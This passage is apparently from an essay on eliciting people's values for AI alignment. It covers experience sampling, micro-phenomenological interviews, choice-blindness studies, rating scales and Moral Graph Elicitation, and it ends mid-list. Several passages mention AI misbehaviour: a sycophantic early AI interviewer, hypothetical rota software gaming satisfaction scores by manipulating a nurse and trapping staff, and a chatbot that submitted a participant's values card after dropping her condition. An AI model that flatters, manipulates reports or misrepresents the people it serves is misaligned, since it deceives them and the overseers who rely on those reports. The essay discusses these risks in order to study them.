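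For specifying values, DES has a more serious limitation than the resources it requires. Heavey and colleagues exclude "meanings, significances, essences, narratives" from what they call inner experience, and keep only what is directly before the mind at the beep. One of their participants, Steven, was reading about Iraq online, but at the beep he was attending to the shape of the letters and their contrast with the screen. The description of that moment rightly contains nothing about the war. Similarly, a nurse at the bedside may be noticing a cold hand or a squeaking chair when the beep sounds. DES will record her feeling that she must not leave if she has it at that instant, but it won't record her conviction that nobody should die alone if that is only the reason she is in the room. Felt value, as the phenomenologists describe it, has depth and stretches over time, and a method that samples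 single instants will miss much of that.

### Going back into one experience

The *micro-phenomenological interview* covers a longer stretch. Claire Petitmengin adapted it from a technique that Pierre Vermersch developed in France in the late 1970s to find out how people solve problems. Olivares, Vargas and colleagues describe four steps in *Neurophenomenology revisited* (2015). First, the interviewer and the participant choose one particular experience. The interviewer then helps the participant relive it by asking about the place, the time and the people there. Next, they go through how it unfolded. Finally, they return to each phase to work out what it consisted of, such as a sensation in the chest or a way of paying attention.

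The interviewer asks how the experience went and avoids asking why. For the nurse's free evening, the interviewer might start with the moment she handed over to the volunteer, then ask what happened next as she walked to her car, and then where in her body she noticed the change. She might say nothing happened until she put the key in the ignition and found she was listening for the call bell.

DES and micro-phenomenology can produce quite different accounts of the same person. Bass-Krueger, Wiedemann and Demšar (2024), in *Comparing Two Methods for Exploring Consciousness*, used both with four students in Ljubljana. The students heard short prompts, such as one about a child dropping an ice cream, and had ten seconds to imagine each scene. DES produced finer detail about the images. One student, called Jelka in the paper, saw every scene in her five DES samples from two viewpoints at once,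 as if watching a film and standing inside it. This never came up in her micro-phenomenological interviews. The micro-phenomenological interviews did show which images came easily and which took effort. They also showed whether the students felt free or constrained by the task, which no DES sample mentioned.

Micro-phenomenology looks better suited to felt values, because a sense of effort or constraint is closer to what matters at the blank box than the borders of a mental image. The evidence is thin, however. One researcher ran all the DES interviews and another ran all the micro-phenomenological ones, and the students imagined different scenes for each method, so some of the differences may come from the interviewers or the scenes.

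The two methods also differ in how far they trust the participant. A DES interviewer keeps asking whether something was really there, which exasperated one student on her first day. A micro-phenomenological interviewer may ask about each sense in turn, which helps people who don't know where to look but could also lead them to report something that wasn't there. Petitmengin recommends that researchers check a report against their own experience. Hurlburt thinks this is harmful because participants' experience may be nothing like the researcher's.

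| Method | What the person reports | When | Who collects it | Main cost | What goes missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience sampling with fixed scales | Ratings on set questions | At the prompt | A phone | Repeated interruptions | Whatever the questions leave out |
| Day reconstruction | A diary of episodes, then ratings | The next day | A questionnaire | One session | Short events within an episode |
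| Descriptive Experience Sampling | What was in experience just before a beep | Within 24 hours | Trained interviewers | Four to ten days, with an interview for each | Meaning, reasons and development over time |
| Micro-phenomenological interview | How one chosen experience unfolded | Minutes to years later | A trained interviewer | Up to an hour or so for a few seconds of experience | How common such experiences are |

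### Pairing reports with brain recordings

The neuroscientist Francisco Varela proposed *neurophenomenology*, in which researchers collect careful reports of experience together with brain recordings and use each to interpret the other. In an early study that Olivares and colleagues describe, participants looked at a pattern of dots until a three-dimensional figure appeared, pressed a button, and said how prepared they had felt. The researchers grouped the trials by these reports, rather than averaging over many trials and treating the variation between them as noise, as researchers usually do. Before the image appeared, activity across the front of the brain was synchronised when people had felt prepared, but not when they had felt unprepared.

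Such studies take a lot of work. In *Investigating Multiple Streams of Consciousness*, each participant trained in DES for four days and then spent nine 25-minute sessions in a brain scanner, with four beeps and an interview each time. This produced 36 moments per person, none from ordinary life. The nurse won't be scanned at a bedside, and a scan couldn't show what her feelings were about. But the hospice could still use the idea of sorting by report. The noisy-choice model treats the difference between her 73 evenings at the bedside and her 27 at home as randomness. If she described what each decision had been like, the hospice might find that the 27 evenings at home fell into two or three kinds.

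### How many moments it takes

Suppose the hospice wants to know how much of the nurse's time at work feels meaningful to her, and the true share is near 30%. To estimate it within 5 percentage points, at the usual 95% level of confidence, the hospice needs

n = 1.96² × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.05² ≈ 323

moments. At six a day, that takes 54 days, and with an hour-long interview for each day it takes 54 hours of the nurse's time and 54 of an interviewer's. A DES study of ordinary length collects between 24 and 60 moments from each person, which would give a margin of error of about 18 points at the lower end and 12 at the upper.

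The formula also assumes that the moments are independent, and six moments from one day seldom are. A good shift makes all six more likely to feel meaningful. If the correlation between moments on the same day is 0.2, the hospice needs twice as many moments (1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2), or about 108 days. Using fewer beeps per day would reduce the problem but make the study last longer.

Sampling 54 nurses for one day each would be much quicker, but it would only show how meaningful the work feels to nurses on average. A system meant to serve this nurse needs her reports from many different moments.

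The hospice may not need a percentage to decide whether to give her some evenings back. It would learn more from one good description of the first evening a volunteer took over than from 323 ratings. Large samples matter for finding out how often something happens, or whether it has become rarer since the volunteers arrived.

### An AI interviewer

Interviewers are scarce, so some researchers have tried to automate the interviews. In July 2026 Carmon and colleagues, who include Hurlburt, described an AI interviewer for DES that runs on Anthropic's Claude. It can interview many people at once, at any hour, on their phones straight after the beep.

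Their first attempt failed. They gave a language model the published records of several hundred hours of DES interviews and told it to interview in Hurlburt's style. Its questions drifted away from the moment of the beep, and it let unclear descriptions pass, accepted answers too easily and was sycophantic. Imitation may have failed because the transcripts contain an expert's questions but not the judgements behind them.

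The team then wrote the judgements down as a procedure in four stages, which the model goes through after every message before it replies.

The first stage is appraisal. The model rates the message on eleven dimensions of quality. Three concern the moment: whether the description sticks to the instant of the beep, whether it separates what was there from what came afterwards, and whether the order of events is clear. The other eight concern the description itself:

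- what form the experience took, such as inner speech or a feeling
- whether vague words like "thinking" have a specific content
- how much concrete detail there is
- whether the person experienced something directly or inferred it
- whether the parts fit together
- what any metaphors literally mean
- what was central and what was peripheral
- whether several reported things were really one experience

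In the second stage, the model updates a record of what was definitely in the experience, what was definitely not, and what remains uncertain. New information goes under "uncertain" until the interview settles it. In the third stage, the model picks up to three weak points to work on, giving priority early in the process to establishing exactly which moment the person is describing. In the last stage, it writes one question that uses the person's own words and makes no assumptions. It must not praise her, confirm her interpretation or press her when she says she doesn't know.

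The model also assesses how directly a person is in touch with the experience she describes, under the rule that "fluency is not access". If the nurse types, "I was thinking about his daughter," the model classifies this as a label, however confident she sounds, until she can say what the thinking consisted of and roughly when it happened. The rule is useful for people like her, who have explained themselves many times. A nurse who has often told friends why she stays can give a polished account of any evening without remembering it.

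The interviewer has not yet been validated. Carmon and colleagues fed it participants' answers from old interviews, compared its choices with the human interviewer's, and revised it until the differences disappeared. Hurlburt reviewed its transcripts, and the team tried it out on simulated participants and on researchers. These checks suggest that it follows Hurlburt's procedure, but no one has yet tested whether it arrives at the same descriptions as an expert. It also takes answers only in words, which may disadvantage people who find their experience hard to put into words.

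Even if it works perfectly, it will save only the interviewer's 54 hours, not the nurse's. It will also share the limitation of DES, which is designed to find out what was present at an instant and to set aside what that meant to her.

### What the largest AI-run interviews record

Much bigger projects already exist, but their questions are of a different kind. Anthropic first tested its Anthropic Interviewer tool on 1,250 professionals, asking how they used AI and felt about it. It then invited everyone with a Claude account to take part during one week of December 2025. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, 80,508 people in 159 countries did so, in 70 languages. The results date from March 2026, according to The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want*.

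The interviewer asked everyone the same main questions and adapted its follow-ups to the answers. It asked, "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" It also asked whether AI had ever taken a step towards that, and whether AI could develop in ways that went against what the person valued. The answers are hopes, opinions and memories. Some describe a feeling vividly. One graduate student who confided in Claude said it was like having "an emotional affair". But the interviewer didn't take people back to a particular moment or help them separate what it was like from what they later thought about it, so most of the answers are not first-person data in the sense used here.

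The AI interviewer did get past people's first answers. Many began by talking about productivity, but when the interviewer asked what that would make possible, some turned out to want evenings with their families. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think alignment researchers should collect reasons like these, and an AI can evidently ask for them at very low cost. Carmon and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Geiecke and Jaravel in which AI-led interviews were comparable in quality to those of an average human expert.

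Asked what she would do with a magic wand, the hospice nurse might well have said she would get rid of paperwork. Asked why, she would have said she wanted more time with patients. A developer who read those answers would have had good reason to build the software that fills gaps in charts. The question about what would go against her values could have brought out her objection, but only if she happened to think of false entries before anyone offered to make them.

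### Values that show only in a crisis

More beeps won't help much with values like her honesty about the chart. Suppose that twice a year somebody asks her to falsify a record, in a conversation lasting two minutes. DES beeps come every 30 minutes on average, so if she is wearing the beeper, the chance that one falls within the conversation is about 2 in 30. Even if she wears it every day, for three of her sixteen waking hours, the chance is only about 1 in 80, and she could expect to catch one such conversation every 40 years. Meanwhile, she would collect many samples from a working life in which honesty hardly ever came to mind.

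The hospice would do better to let the event trigger the report. It could ask her to record a note whenever someone wants her to do something she doesn't want her name on, and interview her the same day. This loses the main advantage of random beeps, which is that nobody has to decide in advance which events matter. A trigger that mentions falsified charts will produce reports about those. A vaguer one, such as any request that makes her hesitate, would catch more that nobody expected, but it would also produce many notes about swapping shifts. These reports also can't show how often such feelings arise in her life as a whole, so the hospice would still need some random samples.

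Some of the events that matter are scheduled in advance. If the hospice knows when the first volunteer will take over, it can arrange to interview her the next day, before she has had to explain the evening to anyone else.

An unexpected crisis can only be studied by interviewing people afterwards, and micro-phenomenology suits this better than DES does. Petitmengin used the method to find out what people with epilepsy experience before a seizure. Olivares and colleagues describe how the interviewers asked each patient to choose one seizure with vivid sensations, then guided the patient back until they felt they were reliving the minutes before it. An interviewer could take the nurse back to the night of the blank box in the same way, starting with where she was standing and what she had in her hands. She may have told the story to several people by then, so the interviewer would have to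 help her recall the night itself rather than the story.

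## How far reports of experience can be trusted

Suppose the hospice interviews the nurse the day after a volunteer first takes over, and she says her free evening felt like a loss. She is sincere, and the interviewer asked no leading questions. Her report could still mislead the hospice in four ways.

| How a report can fail | What might have happened to the nurse | A test |
|---|---|---|
| She misperceives the experience | She was exhausted and took it for a sense of loss | Compare her report with evidence that doesn't depend on her introspection, such as what a colleague noticed |
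| She explains instead of describing | She felt very little, but has since decided that a devoted nurse would miss her patients | Ask nurses who weren't there to guess how she felt, and see whether her account goes beyond their guesses |
| She uses words or scales differently from other people | Her "loss" is what a colleague would call mild regret | Have both of them rate the same described events |
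| The question changes her | She felt no loss until the interviewer asked about the evening | Interview only some nurses, picked at random, and compare what all of them do later |

### Reasons that sound right

People often invent reasons for what they do without realising it. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly everyone said no.

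In another of their experiments, 152 students read a scene from a John Updike novel in which a drunk woman accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a passage about the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moved the students were, yet 86% of those who had read the passage said it had made the scene more moving. Students who hadn't read it predicted much the same thing. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were relying on a shared idea of what makes a scene moving, and that those who had read the passage had mistaken this idea for a memory of being moved.

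The table's test for invented reasons comes from this comparison. If ten nurses who have never met her all guess that she felt a loss, her saying so adds little to what the hospice could have assumed. Her answer is much more informative if they all guess relief. But a match wouldn't prove that she made her answer up, because the obvious explanation is often true.

Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong. They also kept the stakes low, so that people would have little reason to defend an answer. Their experiments therefore can't show how often people are wrong about decisions that matter to them. Nisbett and Wilson also mention research in which stockbrokers and clinical psychologists could say, very roughly, how much weight they gave to different pieces of information. They attribute this to training, since these people had learned rules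 for weighing the information and could recite them. The nurse may be right about the blank box for a similar reason, because her profession taught her that a false entry is a lie. The hospice would then have the correct explanation even if she hadn't found it by introspection.

Their doubts were also limited to reports of the processes that lead to a judgement. They accepted that people know their own sensations, and know more about their own emotions and plans than an observer does. So the experiments are a good reason not to rely on the nurse's account of why the evening felt bad, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it felt bad.

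### Defending a choice they didn't make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. After three of the choices, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face and asked the participant why they had chosen it. Participants immediately noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps. Including people who said afterwards that something had been wrong raised the figure to 26% at most.

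In the other cases, people gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made, which Johansson and colleagues call *choice blindness*. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Some participants praised features that only the wrong face had.

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the experiment with 30 students and added a careful interview after one of the three swapped choices. The photograph lay face down for 17 to 45 minutes while an interviewer helped the student recall how they had made the choice, without ever asking why. Students noticed 20 of 25 swaps (80%) after an interview, but only 16 of 48 (33%) without one (elsewhere the paper gives totals of 24 and 46). The long delay should have made the swaps harder to notice, so the interview evidently helped students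 use a memory that they had not used when answering the ordinary question.

Noticing a swap doesn't show that a student knew why they had chosen a face. It only requires remembering the face, and the interviewer had repeatedly asked the students to picture both faces. Petitmengin and colleagues argue that if the students remembered the moment reliably, their descriptions of how they chose are reliable too. But nobody checked those descriptions against anything else. The researchers suggest recording eye movements, which could confirm, for example, that a student looked at the left-hand face first. Another group could picture the faces for half an hour without describing the choice. If that group noticed as many swaps, the improvement would be due to rehearsing the faces. The interviewer also knew which photographs were wrong and could have unintentionally hinted at it.

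Some students had compared features such as noses and hair, while others had gone by the feeling each face gave them. The researchers could classify 22 of the choices, and six of these rested on feeling alone. All the swaps that students missed among the 22 came from those six, which is the most worrying part of the result for anyone interested in felt value. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that a careful interview may help least when someone has chosen by feeling.

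Some people who seem not to notice that their choice has been swapped have noticed and kept quiet. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) reports two experiments in which 64 people chose between pictures on a computer, which sometimes showed them the picture they hadn't chosen as if they had chosen it. The researchers later explained the trick and asked participants to identify the swapped pairs. Participants identified 135 of the 206 swaps (about 66%) they hadn't mentioned at the time. Of the ten people in the first experiment who had never objected, nine said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment. Participants' pupils also widened when the wrong picture appeared, whether or not they said anything.

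The 66% comes mostly from colour photographs, which are easy to remember. With black-and-white faces like those in the 2005 experiment, people later identified only 20 of the 68 swaps they had let pass. They may also be less likely to suspect a card trick than a computer error. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the original experiment confirmed that people weren't just afraid to speak up. But in the three experiments in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, people reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed less reliable.

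A nurse might similarly let a mistake pass when a confident interviewer reads back a summary of what she said. The hospice could warn her that some summaries will contain a deliberate mistake, then see whether she catches them. She would probably catch most mistakes in her answers about honesty. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* cites a study in which researchers altered people's answers about their own rule-breaking, such as cheating in an exam, and the participants noticed almost every change.

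### Whether people know what they feel

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that people reliably know even their current experience. In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008), he describes his wife telling him that he seems angry about having to do the dishes. He sincerely looks for anger in himself and finds none, but he thinks she is probably right, because she can tell his mood from his face better than he can by introspection. However, he may have been angry without feeling angry, in which case he made no mistake about his experience.

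That reply doesn't answer Schwitzgebel's research on dreams. In a 1942 survey, about 70% of American students said they rarely or never saw colours in their dreams. When Schwitzgebel asked students the same question about sixty years later, fewer than 20% said so. He thinks colour film and television more likely changed what people assumed about their dreams than the dreams themselves. If he is right, many people in at least one of the two periods were wrong about their own dreams.

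Schwitzgebel and Hurlburt tried to settle their differences by interviewing someone together. Their book *Describing Inner Experience?* (2007) centres on conversations with a young woman they call Melanie, who wore Hurlburt's beeper. Both men distrusted people's general claims about their inner lives, such as "I always think in words". Hurlburt believed that careful questioning about single moments could overcome much of the problem, and that Melanie's accounts were broadly right. Schwitzgebel remained doubtful, especially about the details. He worried that a cooperative person might answer questions with details that had never been in her experience, and neither man had another way to check what she had experienced.

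How much an error in the nurse's report matters depends on what the hospice wants to know. Bitbol and Petitmengin (2013), in *On the possibility and reality of introspection*, accept that one person's report may be flawed as a complete and objective account of what went on in her mind. For the hospice, it would be enough to know that the evening felt more like a loss than a relief, even if the nurse is wrong about where in her body she felt it.

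The philosopher Daniel Haybron thinks that people can be wrong about how they feel in broad terms too, particularly about their moods. A toothache is hard to ignore, but a mood can affect everything someone does without her noticing it. The nurse might have been tense for so long that it seems normal to her, as people stop noticing a fridge's hum until it switches off. The hospice could ask her again after two weeks' leave. If she says she hadn't realised how tense she was, that counts against her earlier reports, although the holiday may make her remember work as worse than it was. What her colleagues noticed and how well she slept would help to show whether her earlier or later account is right.

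National Humanities Center's *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* (2011) sets out a more radical theory, on which we always interpret our own thoughts much as we interpret other people's, with inner speech and mental images as extra evidence. If that is right, describing and explaining differ only in degree, and an interviewer should try to get as close to the evidence as possible. "I was listening for the call bell" is closer than "I felt a loss", and leaves the hospice freer to draw its own conclusion.

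### One person's four and another's two

Rating a feeling adds another step, turning the feeling into a number. Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* calls a person's rule for doing this their *reporting function*. Researchers who compare ratings as quantities assume that every one-point step stands for the same change in feeling, and that each number means the same thing to everyone. *A Happy Probability* (2024) argues that researchers should ask how closely these assumptions hold, since they may be close enough to true without holding exactly.

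The best evidence that numerical ratings of feelings mean something comes from Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*. They used about 700,000 observations from surveys that tracked people over time in Germany, the UK and Australia. People who gave their job, partner or neighbourhood a lower score were more likely to leave it later, and people who rated their health lower were more likely to end up in hospital. Those who rated their job six out of seven had a 10% chance of quitting, according to Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships*. A single feelings score predicted these outcomes better than a set of social and economic facts about the person. Kaiser and Oswald don't know how people put numbers on feelings this well. Kaiser also cautions, in Oxford Sparks' *Feelings 'ratings' are highly predictive of future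 behaviour*, that the result may not hold in poorer countries.

The relationship between scores and later actions was close to a straight line. This might seem to show that the steps on the scale are equal, but it doesn't. Suppose f is how satisfied someone is with her job and r is the score she gives it:

r = √f

On this scale, moving from 1 to 2 takes three units of satisfaction and moving from 4 to 5 takes nine. If her chance of leaving is 0.5 − 0.1√f, which equals 0.5 − 0.1r, it falls in a straight line as r rises, even though the steps are unequal.

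Researchers can correct for some differences in how people use a scale by asking everyone to rate the same things. In 2023 Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz and colleagues gave about 3,350 people *calibration questions*, which should have the same answer for everyone. People differed substantially in how they used the scale, and correcting for this changed some findings about well-being but not others.

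Suppose the hospice describes two shifts to the nurse and her colleague, and places them at 2 and 6 on a common scale. She rates the shifts 1 and 3, while he rates them 3 and 5. Her ratings are half the scale value, and his are half the scale value plus 2. If she then rates a night 2 and he rates it 4, both ratings correspond to 4 on the common scale, so the night was equally good for both. This correction works only if they imagine the described shifts in the same way and rate their own nights by the same rule they used for the descriptions, so it would fail for someone who rates other people's shifts more generously than her own.

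To learn what one nurse values, the hospice mostly needs her to use the rating scale the same way over time. Suppose she rates the gap-filling software one in January and four in July. If she rates the two described shifts the same both times, her use of the scale probably hasn't changed, and the hospice should look for a change in her or in the software.

### When the question changes the answer

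People can change their minds in response to a researcher's request without realising it. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell in which students wrote essays against their own opinions. The students' opinions moved towards what they had written, but they reported that they had already held those opinions a week earlier. So the hospice can't find out by asking the nurse whether an interview changed her mind.

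Giving reasons may have a similar effect. Johansson and colleagues (2013) swapped faces as before, then had participants choose between the same pairs again. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* lists this study among those reporting that people's preferences changed after a swap. If the nurse spends an hour explaining why she misses her evenings at the bedside, she may miss them more afterwards.

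The hospice could interview 20 nurses, picked at random, about their first free evening, and leave another 20 alone. If the interviewed nurses then asked for many more of their evenings back than the others, the interviews would probably be the reason. But the interviews might have helped the nurses recognise something they already valued, as a friend's good questions might have, so the result wouldn't show that the interviews had distorted anything.

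### Checking reports against behaviour

Kaiser and Oswald's evidence for trusting people's ratings is that the ratings predict behaviour. But the hospice wanted reports because it couldn't learn enough from behaviour. The record of the evenings the nurse stayed couldn't show whether she stayed out of love or guilt. If the hospice trusts her reports only when they match that record, it will reject the ones from which it could learn something new.

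Early thermometer makers had a similar problem, which the philosopher Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). They had to start from what felt hot or cold because they had no other standard. Once their instruments mostly agreed with these sensations and with one another, they could use the instruments to correct the sensations. We now trust a thermometer over a hand that has just been in ice, to which lukewarm water feels hot.

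The hospice could also start by testing an interview method on cases where behaviour is clear. If a nurse resigns the day she can afford to, and nothing else in her life has changed, she probably disliked the job. A method that had detected her dislike months earlier would deserve more trust when behaviour is ambiguous. It is hard to say how much more, because a method that can detect dislike of a job may still be unable to distinguish love from guilt.

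Using several kinds of evidence also helps, as long as they don't all go wrong for the same reason. Suppose the hospice thinks it equally likely that the nurse does or doesn't value being the one who stays. It has her choices, her interview and a colleague's impression, each of which is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent and all three suggest that she does, the probability that she does is

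0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) = 0.343 / 0.370 ≈ 0.93

If all three always make the same errors, the probability is only 0.7. In Kahneman's cold-water experiment, people's choices agreed with their memories largely because they chose from memory, so the agreement added little evidence.

The pupil measurements in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* are a good example of evidence from a separate source. Some participants who identified swaps afterwards may have been guessing. Pupil size was also weak evidence, since on its own it distinguished swapped pictures from ordinary ones only 66% of the time in one experiment and 61% in the other. But guessing afterwards can't explain why pupils widened during the experiment. Together, the two kinds of evidence make it likely that participants had noticed many of the swaps they didn't mention.

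Nobody has an equally independent sign of what someone values. Widened pupils could show that something surprised the nurse, but not that she thought it dishonest. The hospice can still use her choices, her reports and other people's impressions to correct one another, as long as it doesn't always trust the same one over the others. When they still conflict, somebody has to judge which is most likely to be wrong in that case.

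### When a system learns from the reports

These checks become less reliable once a system learns from the reports, because it can then gain by influencing them. Kaiser and Oswald's surveys measured people's feelings without rewarding anyone for raising the scores. If the hospice trained its rota software to raise the nurse's scores, the software could send her reassuring notes, remind her of worse hospices so that she rates the same night a four instead of a three, or keep her too busy to notice a low mood.

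The hospice could check whether the scores still predict what they used to. Suppose that before the training, 10% of nurses who rated their job six out of seven left within a year, compared with 25% of those who rated it three. Afterwards, nearly everyone rates it six, but 25% leave within a year. The scores have gone up, but the jobs have probably not improved. If the hospice then trained the software to reduce departures as well, the software could learn to make leaving harder, for example by giving the best shifts only to nurses who had agreed to stay another year.

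An AI interviewer could make the problem worse if developers trained it to raise satisfaction. The interviewer that Carmon and colleagues built keeps a profile of each participant and adapts to it in the next session, to help people get better at describing their experience. An interviewer trained to raise satisfaction could use the same kind of profile to learn which questions make a particular nurse sound content.

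Other sources of evidence won't help much if the software influences them too. The software may arrange the nurse's evenings, interview her about them and suggest what she says when her colleague asks how she is. Her choices, her interview and her colleague's impression could then agree because of the software, and the hospice would be wrong to treat them as independent.

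## Turning reports into a training target

Suppose the hospice interviews its staff before any software could influence them. It now has forty transcripts, including the nurse's account of the blank box, and it wants an assistant that acts on what these people value. Training requires a way to tell better answers from worse ones, which a transcript doesn't provide. The developer therefore needs an *alignment target*. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) defines this as a data structure that someone can turn into a training objective.

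The developer could write down the nurse's refusal as a single score, several scores, free text, or a structured record of what she attends to when she chooses.

### Four formats for one refusal

After reading the nurse's account, a rater could score leaving the box blank as an eight and filling it in as a two. A reward model can learn directly from these scores, but someone who saw only the scores couldn't tell that she objects to lying rather than to paperwork.

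Separate scores keep her reasons apart for a little longer. Suppose filling in the box gets 0 for honesty and 9 for kindness to her colleague, while refusing gets 10 and 2. With a weight of 0.4 on honesty and 0.6 on kindness, the totals are

fill in the box: 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 9 = 5.4

refuse: 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2

and the system falsifies the chart by a narrow margin. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention two ways to combine such scores without a weighted sum. A system can let one value decide and use the others only to break ties, or it can require a minimum on one value and then do as well as possible on the rest. Either rule can refuse here however much her colleague would like her to comply, which is closer to her sense that she must not do it. But if honesty always came first, a trivial gain in frankness would outweigh any amount of comfort to a frightened patient. A minimum is safer, provided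 somebody knows where she would set it.

Free text can keep nearly everything she managed to say, including "I couldn't put my name to it", but the model then has to infer what her words imply for a situation she never mentioned. A structured record lists what she looks out for, which leaves the model less to infer.

| Feature of the felt value | Single score | Separate scores | Free text | Record of what she attends to |
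|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is about something | Lost | Only as a label, such as "honesty" | Kept, if she described it | Kept |
| It makes a demand | Lost | Kept, if a minimum protects it | Kept, in her words | Weakened, since a list of things to notice doesn't forbid anything |
| It has depth | Becomes a bigger number | Kept roughly, if honesty comes first | Kept, if she described it | Kept roughly, by leaving out whatever matters only as a means |
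| It stretches over time | Lost | Lost | Kept, if she told the story | Mostly lost |
| It is her own | Lost | Lost, unless her own acts get a separate score | Kept | Easily lost when someone rewrites the record for a machine |

### From an interview to a values card

Klingefjord and colleagues chose the structured record. Their method, *Moral Graph Elicitation*, builds on Charles Taylor's idea of strong evaluation and excludes anything people look for only as a means to something else. Someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may check whether it is open and whether it is quiet enough for a real conversation. Only the second check reflects a value, because it concerns something the person wants to honour.

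They call such checks *constitutive attentional policies*, because the person regards paying attention to these things as part of living well. A *values card* lists a few that belong together, under a title and a one-line summary. The format separates the different things people mean by the same word. One person who values honesty attends to how strong the evidence is, another to how the listener might misread the words, and a third to bodily "sensations of openness or constriction" while speaking. All three would tick "honesty" on a questionnaire, but each gets a different card. As the third card shows, the format can include a feeling that the person consults.

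A chatbot running on GPT-4 conducts the interviews. In the trial, each participant chose one of three messages that a user might send to ChatGPT and said what ChatGPT should consider when replying. In one, a Christian girl was considering an abortion. In another, a parent wanted to know how to handle a ten-year-old who wouldn't do his homework. In the third, a user asked which weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 had used.

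Many people begin with a rule or a slogan. The chatbot asks what good thing the rule protects, or about a time when they lived by it, or what someone they admire would notice. When it has enough information, it drafts a card, which the participant can revise. If people following the new card would attend to exactly the same things as people following an existing one, the system merges the two cards.

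### Asking which value is wiser

Collecting cards doesn't settle which one a model should follow. Klingefjord and colleagues asked participants which values were wiser instead of holding a vote, because a vote ignores the situations in which each value applies and what people learn over their lives. They defined one value as wiser than another in a given context if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other, because the wiser value clarifies what the other was really about or balances it against something else that matters.

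Few people could apply that definition unaided, so GPT-4 wrote short stories about someone who moves from one value to the other. In one story, a parent who wants to instil discipline comes to think that the underlying aim was always a sense of achievement, and that curiosity is a better route to it. Participants read three stories each and said whether the person had become wiser. If most said yes, the system drew an arrow between the two cards for that context. The cards and arrows form the *moral graph*.

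Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages, to find the winning cards. Each card passes most of its score to the cards that people judged wiser. Suppose 10 of 12 readers think "truthful records" wiser than "complete records", and 3 of 4 other readers think "records a stranger could rely on" wiser than "truthful records". "Truthful records" would win by number of votes, 10 to 3. But PageRank, with its usual settings, gives "complete records" about 0.18, "truthful records" about 0.34 and "records a stranger could rely on" about 0.47, so the last one wins.

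The ranking can therefore raise a value that few people hold but others recognise once they see it. In the abortion scenario, "Informed Autonomy" was the most common card among participants who had had or considered an abortion. As more people took part, it rose in the PageRank order, while its rank by direct votes slipped slightly. But the winner in the invented example depends on the judgement of four readers.

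### The trial with 500 Americans

The researchers recruited 500 people who matched the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. Half finished within 15 minutes, and 97% arrived at a card. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, and the judgements formed only one small loop.

Afterwards, 89.1% of participants said they felt well represented by the process. The researchers also showed people their own card beside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89% said theirs was in a fair position. The paper's abstract presents this as agreement that the graph was fair, but the question covered only three of the 85 cards.

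Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two comparison groups of 300 people, who voted on one another's short statements, and the moral graph did better on every relevant survey question. This is encouraging, but people might feel better represented after 15 minutes with an attentive interviewer than after voting on strangers' statements, regardless of how their answers are later used.

One published transcript shows how a card can misrepresent someone who approves it. A participant began by writing that an abortion would be murder. The chatbot asked her about a time when she had thought she was pregnant, and produced a card called "Religious Adherence", about helping users follow their religious beliefs. She accepted it only for Christian users, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot told her that the card "wouldn't be used to guide interactions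 with all users" and asked again. She repeated her condition twice more, and the chatbot thanked her and submitted the card without it. But the graph is meant to guide a model that everyone uses. If she then said in the survey that she felt well represented, her answer is included in the 89.1%.

Klingefjord and colleagues present this conversation as a success because it moved from a slogan to something more personal. It did so to some extent, but it also removed a conviction that she had stated clearly and that would have been hard to reconcile with other people's cards.

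The stories could have influenced the results too. GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. Researchers could measure this effect by showing other participants a story that runs in the opposite direction. The evidence that cards carry over to new situations is also ambiguous. Participants chose cards written for other scenarios about as often as cards written for their own (38.3% and 38.2%), but this would also happen if people simply picked whatever sounded admirable.

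The trial covered three messages in one country, and the researchers didn't train a model on the graph. They only outlined how a developer might do it, by finding the context at each point in a conversation, looking up the winning card, and having people or another model rate how well each possible answer follows that card.

### What developers have trained since

Later in 2024, Edelman and Klingefjord released the Meaning Alignment Institute's *WiseLLama-8B*, a small model they made by further training one of Meta's. For each of a set of invented questions, a language model identified what would be important to attend to in the situation and wrote an answer based on that. The new model learned to imitate these answers and to mark the consideration behind each passage.

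This shows that a model can learn to produce answers in the format of the cards. But the training conversations were synthetic, so the considerations came from a language model, not the 500 Americans. Klingefjord's funding proposal, *Wise AI*, had promised a paper and an evaluation by crowd workers. The model's page mentions no accompanying paper, and the final report on the grant gives no results. Nobody yet knows whether people who use a model trained this way find that it serves their values better.

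### The nurse's refusal, step by step

Suppose an interviewer takes the nurse back to the night of the blank box and writes down what she says:

"I had the pen on the box. My face went hot before I'd thought anything. Then I thought of his daughter, who reads that chart every time she comes in. I like my colleague and would have done nearly anything else he asked, but I couldn't put my name to it."

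A values card made from this might be called "Truthful records" and list four things to attend to:

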